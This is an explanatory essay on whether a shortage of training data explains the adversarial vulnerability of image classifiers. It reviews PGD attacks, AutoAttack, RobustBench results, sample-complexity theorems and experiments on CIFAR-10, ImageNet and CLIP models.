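# Does a shortage of training data explain adversarial vulnerability?

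## Adversarial vulnerability and how it is measured

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine learning model to fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors, even though it classifies ordinary inputs well. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers have found them in speech recognition, question answering and malware detection, but have studied them most closely in image classifiers, where a change can be hard for a person to notice yet easy to specify exactly. A neural network with standard training, which uses only unaltered examples, can label about 95% of new photographs correctly, but its accuracy can fall to zero under attack.

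Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed one of several competing explanations: the difficulty is at least partly statistical. They argued that learning to resist attack has a much larger sample complexity than learning to classify, meaning that it takes many more training examples to reach a given accuracy. A dataset big enough for the ordinary task may then be too small for the robust one. If so, more data should reduce the vulnerability. Testing this requires measuring vulnerability, and the usual measures need some care because a weak attack makes a model look robust and the size of the remaining problem depends on what the model is compared with.

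### Images, radii and attackers

Most of the experiments use one of two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Models commonly process these images at 224 by 224 pixels, or roughly 150,000 numbers per image.

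The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. In the ℓ∞ setting (read "ell-infinity") the limit applies to each number separately. An altered image $x'$ is within the radius of the original $x$ if

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

The usual radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. At 8/255, an attack can change a colour value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and it can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each independently. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the field chose these radii so that the true label should stay the same.

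In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) altered a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat within 8/255, and the classifier labelled it a dog, even though its designers had built it to withstand attack. When magnified, the change had a recognisable structure. Some of the other changes they found looked like noise.

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient shows which way to nudge each of the image's 3,072 values to raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs, so it has to search by trial and error, which takes many queries. Robust models should withstand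 white-box attackers, so the measurements below normally assume white-box access.

### Training against attack

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that an attack alters afresh at each step. Schmidt and colleagues write its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

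Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the altered image within radius ε that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over images, as small as possible. With ε set to zero, the formula reduces to standard training.

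Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write as

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed the current image to the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
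2. Discard the size of each gradient entry and keep its sign. Move each value by a fixed step α, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Project the result, the operation Π: pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or left the valid pixel range.
4. Start again from the new image.

Huang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A colour value that starts at 100 and always has a positive sign moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. The remaining steps are still useful. As the other values change, the gradient changes with them, and some values turn out to have gone the wrong way and reverse. (Despite the name, the attack climbs: it raises the loss, where ordinary gradient descent would lower it.)

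Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes around eleven times as much computation as standard training, because each weight update needs ten gradient computations to build the attacked images and one more to learn from them.

### Robust accuracy, training error and the gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. For a set $S$ of $n$ labelled images it is

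$$A_\varepsilon(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x')=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\ \text{with}\ \|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x')$ now stands for the class the model picks and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single successful alteration anywhere within the radius is enough to lose the image. Since "no alteration" is also within the radius, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

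Two further quantities matter for the argument about data. The robust training error is the share of its own training images that a model gets wrong under attack, and the robust generalization gap is how much robust accuracy drops between training images and new ones:

$$E_{\text{train}}=1-A_\varepsilon(S_{\text{train}}),\qquad G=A_\varepsilon(S_{\text{train}})-A_\varepsilon(S_{\text{test}}).$$

Adding the robust training error and the gap gives $E_{\text{train}}+G=1-A_\varepsilon(S_{\text{test}})$, which is the robust test error. Suppose an attack fools a CIFAR-10 model on 5,000 of its 50,000 training images and on 4,000 of the 10,000 test images. The robust training error is 10%. Robust accuracy is 90% on the training images and 60% on the test images, so the gap is 30 points. The robust test error is 40%, the sum of the two. This holds for any model, provided both accuracies are measured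 with the same attack.

A shortage of training data shows up as a gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, because the model has learned to resist attacks on images it has seen but not on new ones. Failure on the training images themselves is a different problem, and more images of the same kind would not obviously fix it. They could even make it worse, since the model would have more to fit. In the case that prompted the 2018 paper, the gap accounted for nearly all of the errors under attack. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fully fitted the training set, including the attacked images. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

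### AutoAttack and the current record

Robust accuracy depends on every image within the radius, and no one can check them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard (no known method is efficient in the worst case) even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the images that no attack fools. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but the count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

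To make the bound tight and comparable between models, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses a loss based on the margin between the model's class scores, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes using up to 5,000 queries to the model. It doesn't use gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are uninformative. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

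AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Zhang and colleagues tailored an attack to one defence and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% under AutoAttack to 11%. For this reason RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, excludes the designs that most often confuse standard attacks: models with zero gradients, models that use randomness, and models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify. It also records the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for each entry by any attack.

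In April 2026, a network with standard training was last in the CIFAR-10 ranking for a radius of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The leader was a larger network of the same family, a WideResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 after adversarial training with 300 million generated images. It had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leader's network, had a higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranked second because a tailored attack reduced it to 73.10%. The only entry from 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

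*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 1.26 points above the ranked leader, but the result is not in the ranking. The model is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was trained for 10,000 epochs and has a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% with a smaller transformer in 2026. The record has therefore risen only slightly since 2024, and the best model still misclassifies roughly a quarter of the test images under attack.

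### How large is the deficit?

A model's robustness deficit is the difference between its robust accuracy and some reference level. The figure of "roughly a quarter" uses perfect accuracy as the reference, but other levels are possible, and the choice changes the deficit by several points.

Under attack, the top-ranked model classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gets 2,629 wrong. It gets 632 of those wrong even without an attack, so the attack causes the other 1,997 errors. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore 26.29 points below 100% and 19.97 points below its own clean accuracy.

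The second figure leaves out ordinary mistakes, which seems fairer for a question about attacks, but a model can shrink this deficit by getting worse at unaltered images, because it is measured against the model's own clean accuracy. One entry low in the ranking, a small network designed for mathematically provable robustness, has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. Its deficit is 12.09 points, much smaller than the leader's, though it fails on two thirds of the attacked images.

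Adversarial training pushes models in this direction, if less drastically. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 ranked robust models with that of ordinary models on the same datasets. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 87.49%. That is 12.01 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%, and on average 7.59 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, whose median is 96.00%. Both of these ordinary accuracies can serve as reference levels for the leader:

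| Reference level | Accuracy | Leader's robustness deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Every image correct | 100% | 26.29 points |
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 25.79 points |
| Median ordinary model of matched architecture | 96.00% | 22.29 points |
| The leader's own clean accuracy | 93.68% | 19.97 points |

The matched figure is less precise than its two decimals suggest. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and public code, with differing training recipes, and about half of the matches across all the datasets are stand-ins for the exact architecture. The leader's match is a stand-in because no one has published an ordinary accuracy for its architecture. The recipe alone can shift the baseline by more than a point. Bunzel lists the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0%, while the network of the same design at the bottom of the RobustBench list has 94.78%. Still, the average loss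 of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost the same when only exact matches are counted, at 7.92 points, so the stand-ins do not explain the loss.

The choice of reference level matters more on ImageNet. The top model at 4/255 in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%, while the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 91.00%. The top model's deficit is 16.68 points relative to its own clean accuracy, 28.88 relative to the best ordinary model's and 37.88 relative to perfect accuracy. Human accuracy on the same attacked images could also serve as the reference level. It is probably below 100%, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that some attacked CIFAR-10 images also fool people.

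## The argument that robust learning needs more data

Whichever reference level one picks, the deficit needs an explanation. The one that Schmidt and colleagues offer breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. For some distributions of data, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning.
2. Natural images resemble those distributions.
3. Existing image datasets are large enough for ordinary learning but fall short of the larger number.
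4. Therefore much of the vulnerability that researchers observe comes from too little data.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that such distributions exist and give experimental evidence of a data shortage. The claim that these distributions resemble natural images rests mostly on analogy and is the weakest step in the argument.

### Two overlapping clouds

The proof uses a very simple classification problem. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A vector $\theta^*$, which the learner doesn't know, marks the centre of the positive class, and $-\theta^*$ marks the centre of the negative class. An example is its class centre plus random Gaussian noise:

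$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d .$$

The condition on the length of $\theta^*$ means that a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so when $d$ is large, the noise in each coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

One example is still enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies its single example by the label to get a list of weights, $w=yx$, and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum $\sum_j w_jx_j$. With high probability, this classifier has an error of at most 1%. (As one of the conference reviewers of Schmidt and colleagues pointed out, this works only because the classes are mirror images, so that an example of one class also reveals where the other one lies.)

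Robust classification takes more. If the learner averages $n$ labelled examples to get its weights, its robust error is at most 1% once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for radii up to 1/4. No algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a (smaller) constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any learner is almost 50%, and a classifier that always gives the same answer does as well as that. The number of examples that robust learning needs therefore lies in the range

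$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n_{\text{robust}}\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

The lower limit applies to every learner, including neural networks, however much computation it uses. For radii below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough for robust learning too, so robust learning needs more data than standard learning only at larger radii.

The gap arises because errors in the weights mostly cancel on a random input, while an attacker can make them all add up. Suppose $d=3{,}072$, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the noise level is 4.8, and each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1. After one example, each weight consists of a signal of size 1 and noise of typical size 4.8. On a new positive example, the signal contributes 3,072 to the sum. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a spread of about 1,300, so the sum has the right sign about 99% of the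 time. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the sum drops by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about 3,000, almost the entire signal.

| | Weights from one example | Weights from five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum for a positive example | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Random spread (standard deviation) | about 1,300 | about 630 |
| Most that the attacker can subtract | about 3,000 | about 1,460 |
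| Ordinary error | about 1% | under 0.001% |
| Robust error | about 48% | about 0.5% |

Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in the weights, and that noise is what the attacker exploits.

A cleverer learner faces a similar limit. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of the class centre has small coordinates. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no learner can do better than guessing. The attacker can do this as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. The largest of $d$ random coordinates grows with $\sqrt{\log d}$, which gives the bound its logarithm. The same shift defeats every learner, which fits the known fact that an attack built against one neural network often works on another.

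### Why √d is not a forecast

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388. The theorem does not imply that robust learning needs 55 times as many images as CIFAR-10 has (2.8 million) or 388 times as many as ImageNet has (some 470 million).

The theorem describes how the requirement grows with $d$, and its constants are loose. At a radius of 0.25, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5 for the smaller images and 24 for the larger ones. The guarantee in the paper's appendix requires $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, or 222 at CIFAR-10's size, but five were enough in the calculation above, even with far more noise than the guarantee allows. The lower limit is even looser. With the appendix's constants and a noise level of 4.8, it is about 0.02 examples, so it rules out nothing until the dimension is much higher.

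The model's units don't carry over to photographs either. In the model, ε is measured against a signal of size 1 in every coordinate, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for photographs. The number of pixels is also a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because enlarging a picture from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies √d by seven without adding anything to what the picture shows. Finally, ordinary learning takes one example in the model but thousands on CIFAR-10, so the ratio of the data needed for robust learning to the data needed for ordinary learning may not be the same.

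### Larger gaps, and none

The size of the gap depends heavily on the distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a flat boundary can separate with every example at least the attack radius away from it, so that a perfectly robust classifier exists. For some of these distributions, ordinary error falls in proportion to $1/n$ whatever the dimension, while no learner can guarantee a robust error that falls faster than $d/n$. The gap is then a factor of $d$, which for CIFAR-10 would be 3,072 instead of 55. It arises because the learner has to place the boundary exactly, which requires seeing examples close to the boundary. If the classes are further apart than the radius requires, by some margin γ, robust error falls like $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ whatever the dimension.

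*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an even larger gap. In its construction, all coordinates but one are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate also reveals the label, but it is tiny. An ordinary learner uses that coordinate and is always right. An attacker can erase it, so a robust learner has to learn the table and can only guess at combinations it hasn't seen. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction needs just 23 coordinates. The table then has about 4.2 million entries, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%, and the average robust accuracy of any learner is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with the dimension.

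Two papers from 2026 seem to count against this argument. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had proved the same slightly earlier for problems where some classifier in the family makes no errors, even under attack. In that case, a family of classifiers with VC dimension $V$ (a measure of the family's flexibility) needs on the order of $V/\eta$ examples to reach an error of $\eta$, with or without an attacker.

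The new results don't contradict the 2018 theorem, because they cover the worst distribution a learner could face, where ordinary learning already needs many examples. Linear classifiers on 3,072 numbers have a VC dimension of 3,073, so in the worst case they need hundreds of thousands of examples to reach 1% error, ignoring constants. The two Gaussian clouds require far fewer. When ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than the worst case, robust learning can need more than ordinary learning does, but whether it does depends on the data. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about natural images.

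### Do natural images resemble these distributions?

Schmidt and colleagues also supply a counterexample. In their second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and the two classes are centered on opposite corners of a cube. Each coordinate of an example agrees with its class's corner a little more often than not. With 3,072 coordinates, agreement on two in three is enough for a learner to reach 1% ordinary error from one example, just as in the Gaussian model. A robust linear classifier again needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, one example is enough for robust learning too. An attacker with a radius below 1 can turn a +1 into 0.1, but rounding turns it back into +1. So two kinds of data can require equally few examples for ordinary learning, yet differ by a factor of about √d in how many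 they require for robust learning.

Handwritten digits behave much like the binary model. In MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits, most pixels are almost black or almost white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of a network, the network needed significantly fewer of these images to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Many colour values in photographs lie in the middle of the range, where a small change can carry them across a threshold. But a reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues' paper doubted that the binary model explains MNIST, since it treats the pixels of a class as independent and ignores how they fit together into shapes.

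Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made photographs more binary by pushing the colour values of all CIFAR-10 images towards the two ends of the range, which leaves the pictures recognisable. They then trained and tested on the new versions. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 43.2% on the original images and 79.7% on strongly saturated ones, with no extra images. Clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Part of the rise in robust accuracy may reflect a weaker attack, because 8/255 is a smaller share of the contrast in a saturated picture. Even so, how much data is enough clearly depends on what the data are like, and ordinary photographs compare unfavourably here.

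A rival explanation, under which the amount of data would be irrelevant, is that images of different classes lie so close together that an attacker could turn one into the other. No classifier could then be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A robust classifier can exist only if this distance is at least twice the attack radius, so that the regions an attacker can reach from the two images do not overlap.

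| Dataset | Twice the usual radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes in all four datasets are far enough apart for a robust classifier, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which the figures leave out. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 of 255 levels in at least one colour value, and a robust classifier needs a difference of only about 16.

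Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the classes as a whole are separated like this. It assigns an input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who stays within the radius can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. But building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only some of them. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, not all the images that the same process could have produced. Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

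The wide separation between image classes removes the rival explanation for most of the deficit, so a shortage of data remains a possible cause. If anything, though, it counts against taking the Gaussian model as a literal description of photographs, because the Gaussian clouds overlap and the image classes apparently don't. The separation also doesn't imply that robust learning needs little data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that little is needed when classes are well separated, but their result requires a flat boundary (or one that is flat after a fixed transformation of the data), and a flat boundary doesn't divide photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Ding and colleagues also found that distance alone doesn't determine robustness. They built variants of MNIST with the same average distance between classes, and the share of predictions that withstood attack still ranged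 from about 90% on blurred digits to almost 99% on purely black-and-white ones.

The most direct evidence for a resemblance comes from Prach and Lampert, who looked in CIFAR-10 for the faint but informative directions that their own construction relies on. They ranked 3,072 directions by how much the images vary along them (principal component analysis) and trained networks on images that kept only some of the directions. Without the 512 strongest directions, the images retain about 2% of their variation, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on only the 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variation, correctly classified over 99% of its training images but only about 43% of test images.

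A further test kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but dropped those in between. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on test images, while robust training reached 35%. Ordinary networks can evidently rely on signals so faint that a small attack would erase them. A robust network can't rely on those signals, so it generalises less well from the same number of images. This is the pattern we would expect if a shortage of data explained adversarial vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether robust learning from photographs needs five times as much data or five million times as much.

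Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound might not apply to photographs. The noise in photographs could be smaller, relative to the signal, than their model assumes. The bound also applies to learners that must work for almost any class centre, and a learner with good prior information about real images could need less data. Convolutional networks already have some of that information built in, because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image.

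### Do existing datasets fall short?

To find out how robust accuracy depends on the number of training images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Each subset contained the smaller ones and had the same balance of classes. They attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD and, for each subset size, kept the best result over several model sizes and training radii. On all three datasets, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. SVHN is the most informative case because it has more than 600,000 training images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped rising at a much smaller subset size than robust accuracy did.

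Their training curves show a similar pattern. On MNIST, a network's robust accuracy was around 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47% on test images, the best published result at the time, and about 50 points higher on training images. The CIFAR-10 network still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it had generalised fairly well in the ordinary sense and failed mainly under attack.

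Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same amount of computation for each network. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack. With CIFAR-100 and MNIST included, the results follow an S-shaped curve in which accuracy stays near chance when data are scarce, then rises steadily with each doubling, and levels off as it approaches 100%. CIFAR-10 is still on the rising part of the curve.

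Their attacker is much weaker than the usual one, though. It can make a change with a straight-line length (ℓ2 norm) of at most 36/255, or about 0.14. The usual attacker can move all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, which gives a change of length 1.74, about twelve times as long. A slope measured against the weaker attacker may not hold for the stronger one.

Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 radius, using 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and then the full training set. Robust accuracy on test images kept rising with no sign of levelling off. On MNIST and its variants it levelled off at about 27,000 images, fewer than half of the 60,000 available, even on blurred versions where the networks were still clearly vulnerable. So CIFAR-10 does look too small, but a shortage of images of the same kind doesn't seem to explain the networks' vulnerability on the blurred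 digits.

### What a larger dataset would guarantee

Even if all three premises hold, the theorem shows only that robust learning fails with too few examples. It doesn't guarantee that a learner with enough examples will succeed. In the Gaussian model, a particular learner that averages its examples does succeed, but the proof relies on the data having exactly the form the model assumes. No comparable result covers a neural network trained on photographs.

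Prach and Lampert prove that whenever the classes are far enough apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image becomes robust given enough data. But for CIFAR-10's dimension and a perturbation radius of 8/255, the number of training images this requires has about 3,700 digits.

More data may never make other learners robust. Adversarial training looks for a single model with the lowest possible robust training error, and Montasser cites an earlier proof, which he co-authored, that this strategy can fail even for very simple families of classifiers. In those cases the model fits all its attacked training examples but still has a substantial robust error on new ones, no matter how many examples it gets. The remedy in both 2026 papers is to train many models on different subsets of the data and take a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool any one model, but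 the same alteration fools few of the others, so the majority is usually right.

The examples behind that proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that networks trained on photographs fail for the same reason. Still, the examples weaken the inference from the CIFAR-10 curves that the dataset is too small. A large robust generalization gap could also mean that the training method makes poor use of the dataset, in which case a better method would close part of the gap with the same images. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest looking for variants of adversarial training that do this.

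Schmidt and colleagues postulate that the difficulty of training robust classifiers stems "at least partially" from the larger sample complexity. This claim requires only that more data would remove some of the deficit, and the subset experiments support it well for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert make a much stronger claim, that the amount of training data is "the main factor determining the robust performance". As evidence, they report that extra computation helped far less than extra data, that a convolutional network and a plainer design performed about equally well after long training, and that their networks could fit attacked training images almost perfectly.

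In those comparisons, data mattered more than the other factors varied, but the networks were small and the attacker was weak. For the strong claim to hold more generally, the slope would have to continue well beyond 50,000 images, and networks would have to keep fitting their attacked training images as the number of images grows. Subsets of an existing dataset can't test either condition, because both concern datasets larger than those Schmidt and colleagues had.

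## Why standard training on huge datasets leaves models vulnerable

Datasets far larger than CIFAR-10 at first seem to count against the idea that a shortage of data explains vulnerability. ImageNet has 24 times as many training images, and CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, have trained on between 400 million and 5 billion. If a shortage of data caused vulnerability, such models should at least resist attack better than a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small photographs.

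Models given standard training on large datasets remain vulnerable to gradient attacks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) trained this way on ImageNet. It classifies 76.52% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. For comparison, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, gave a ResNet-50 standard training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% without an attack to 66.5% at an attack radius of 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. Fort showed in 2021 that CLIP is vulnerable too.

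A score of zero hides any small improvement, and telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling ten apart. So the comparison doesn't rule out that the extra images helped a little, but they clearly didn't come close to solving the problem.

### Do larger datasets help at all?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. Averaged over six kinds of alteration, this rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

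The largest dataset is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the fitted line drops by about 13 points across that range, from 36% to 23%. If it continued at the same slope, it would reach zero at about $4\times10^{17}$ images. This extrapolation illustrates how slow the improvement is, but it is not a forecast.

Even this slope probably overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59). When the fit includes both data and model size, a tenfold increase in data is associated with an improvement of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 for a tenfold increase in model size. But it is hard to separate two quantities that rise together with only 36 models, and among CLIP models of the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. The kind of data also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2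 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two large SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

However, none of these figures is a robust accuracy. The alterations were random shifts in colour and brightness, semi-transparent geometric masks, manipulations with added objects, common image corruptions and changes of artistic style. No attack used a model's gradient, and no perturbation radius limited the changes. The ResNet-50 in this comparison misclassified nearly half of the images it had previously classified correctly, whereas the ImageNet ResNet-50 above misclassifies all of them under a gradient attack that people can barely see. The study is good evidence that bigger models cope better with disturbances that nobody has tailored to them, but it provides little evidence about the worst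 case within a small radius.

### What standard training rewards

The usual reply to the objection is that the sample complexity argument concerns learners that aim at robustness, while standard training aims only to lower the average loss on unaltered images. Any pattern that helps predict the label lowers that loss, even if an attacker could easily erase it.

This difference does not appear in the Gaussian model behind the 2018 theorem. There, the averaging learner becomes robust after a handful of examples, even though it is trained without attacks. Every coordinate carries an equally strong signal, so the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one.

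A small change to the model separates the two. The model still has 3,072 coordinates, but the class centre is now +1 or −1 in only 72 of them and +0.1 or −0.1 in the other 3,000. The noise level is 4, the attack radius is 0.25, and the learner has unlimited data, so it knows the centre exactly.

| | Classifier using all coordinates | Classifier using the 72 strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum for a positive example | 102 | 72 |
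| Random spread (standard deviation) | about 40 | about 34 |
| Most that the attacker can subtract | 93 | 18 |
| Ordinary error | about 0.6% | about 1.7% |
| Robust error | about 41% | about 5.6% |

An ordinary learner does best by using every coordinate. Each faint coordinate is almost useless on its own, but together they cut the ordinary error by about two thirds. The attacker can move each of them by 0.25, which is more than its signal, so that on average it points to the wrong class. More data wouldn't change the left column, because its figures don't include sampling error.

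If photographs are like this, the failure of ImageNet and CLIP models is no evidence against Schmidt and colleagues. But then a shortage of data can explain only why models trained on attacked images still fall short, not the vulnerability of models with standard training, which made adversarial examples famous.

### Fragile features that generalise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs really contain patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

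$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature. The 3,000 faint coordinates in the example above are non-robust features.

Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Pick a target class at random for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. The change has a straight-line length of at most 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1.
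3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the new dataset simply looks mislabelled: a picture of a dog may carry the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on this dataset from scratch, again in the standard way, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the figure was 87.9%. Since the targets were random, the content a person would see in the training images was almost useless for predicting their labels. The network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned carried over to real photographs.

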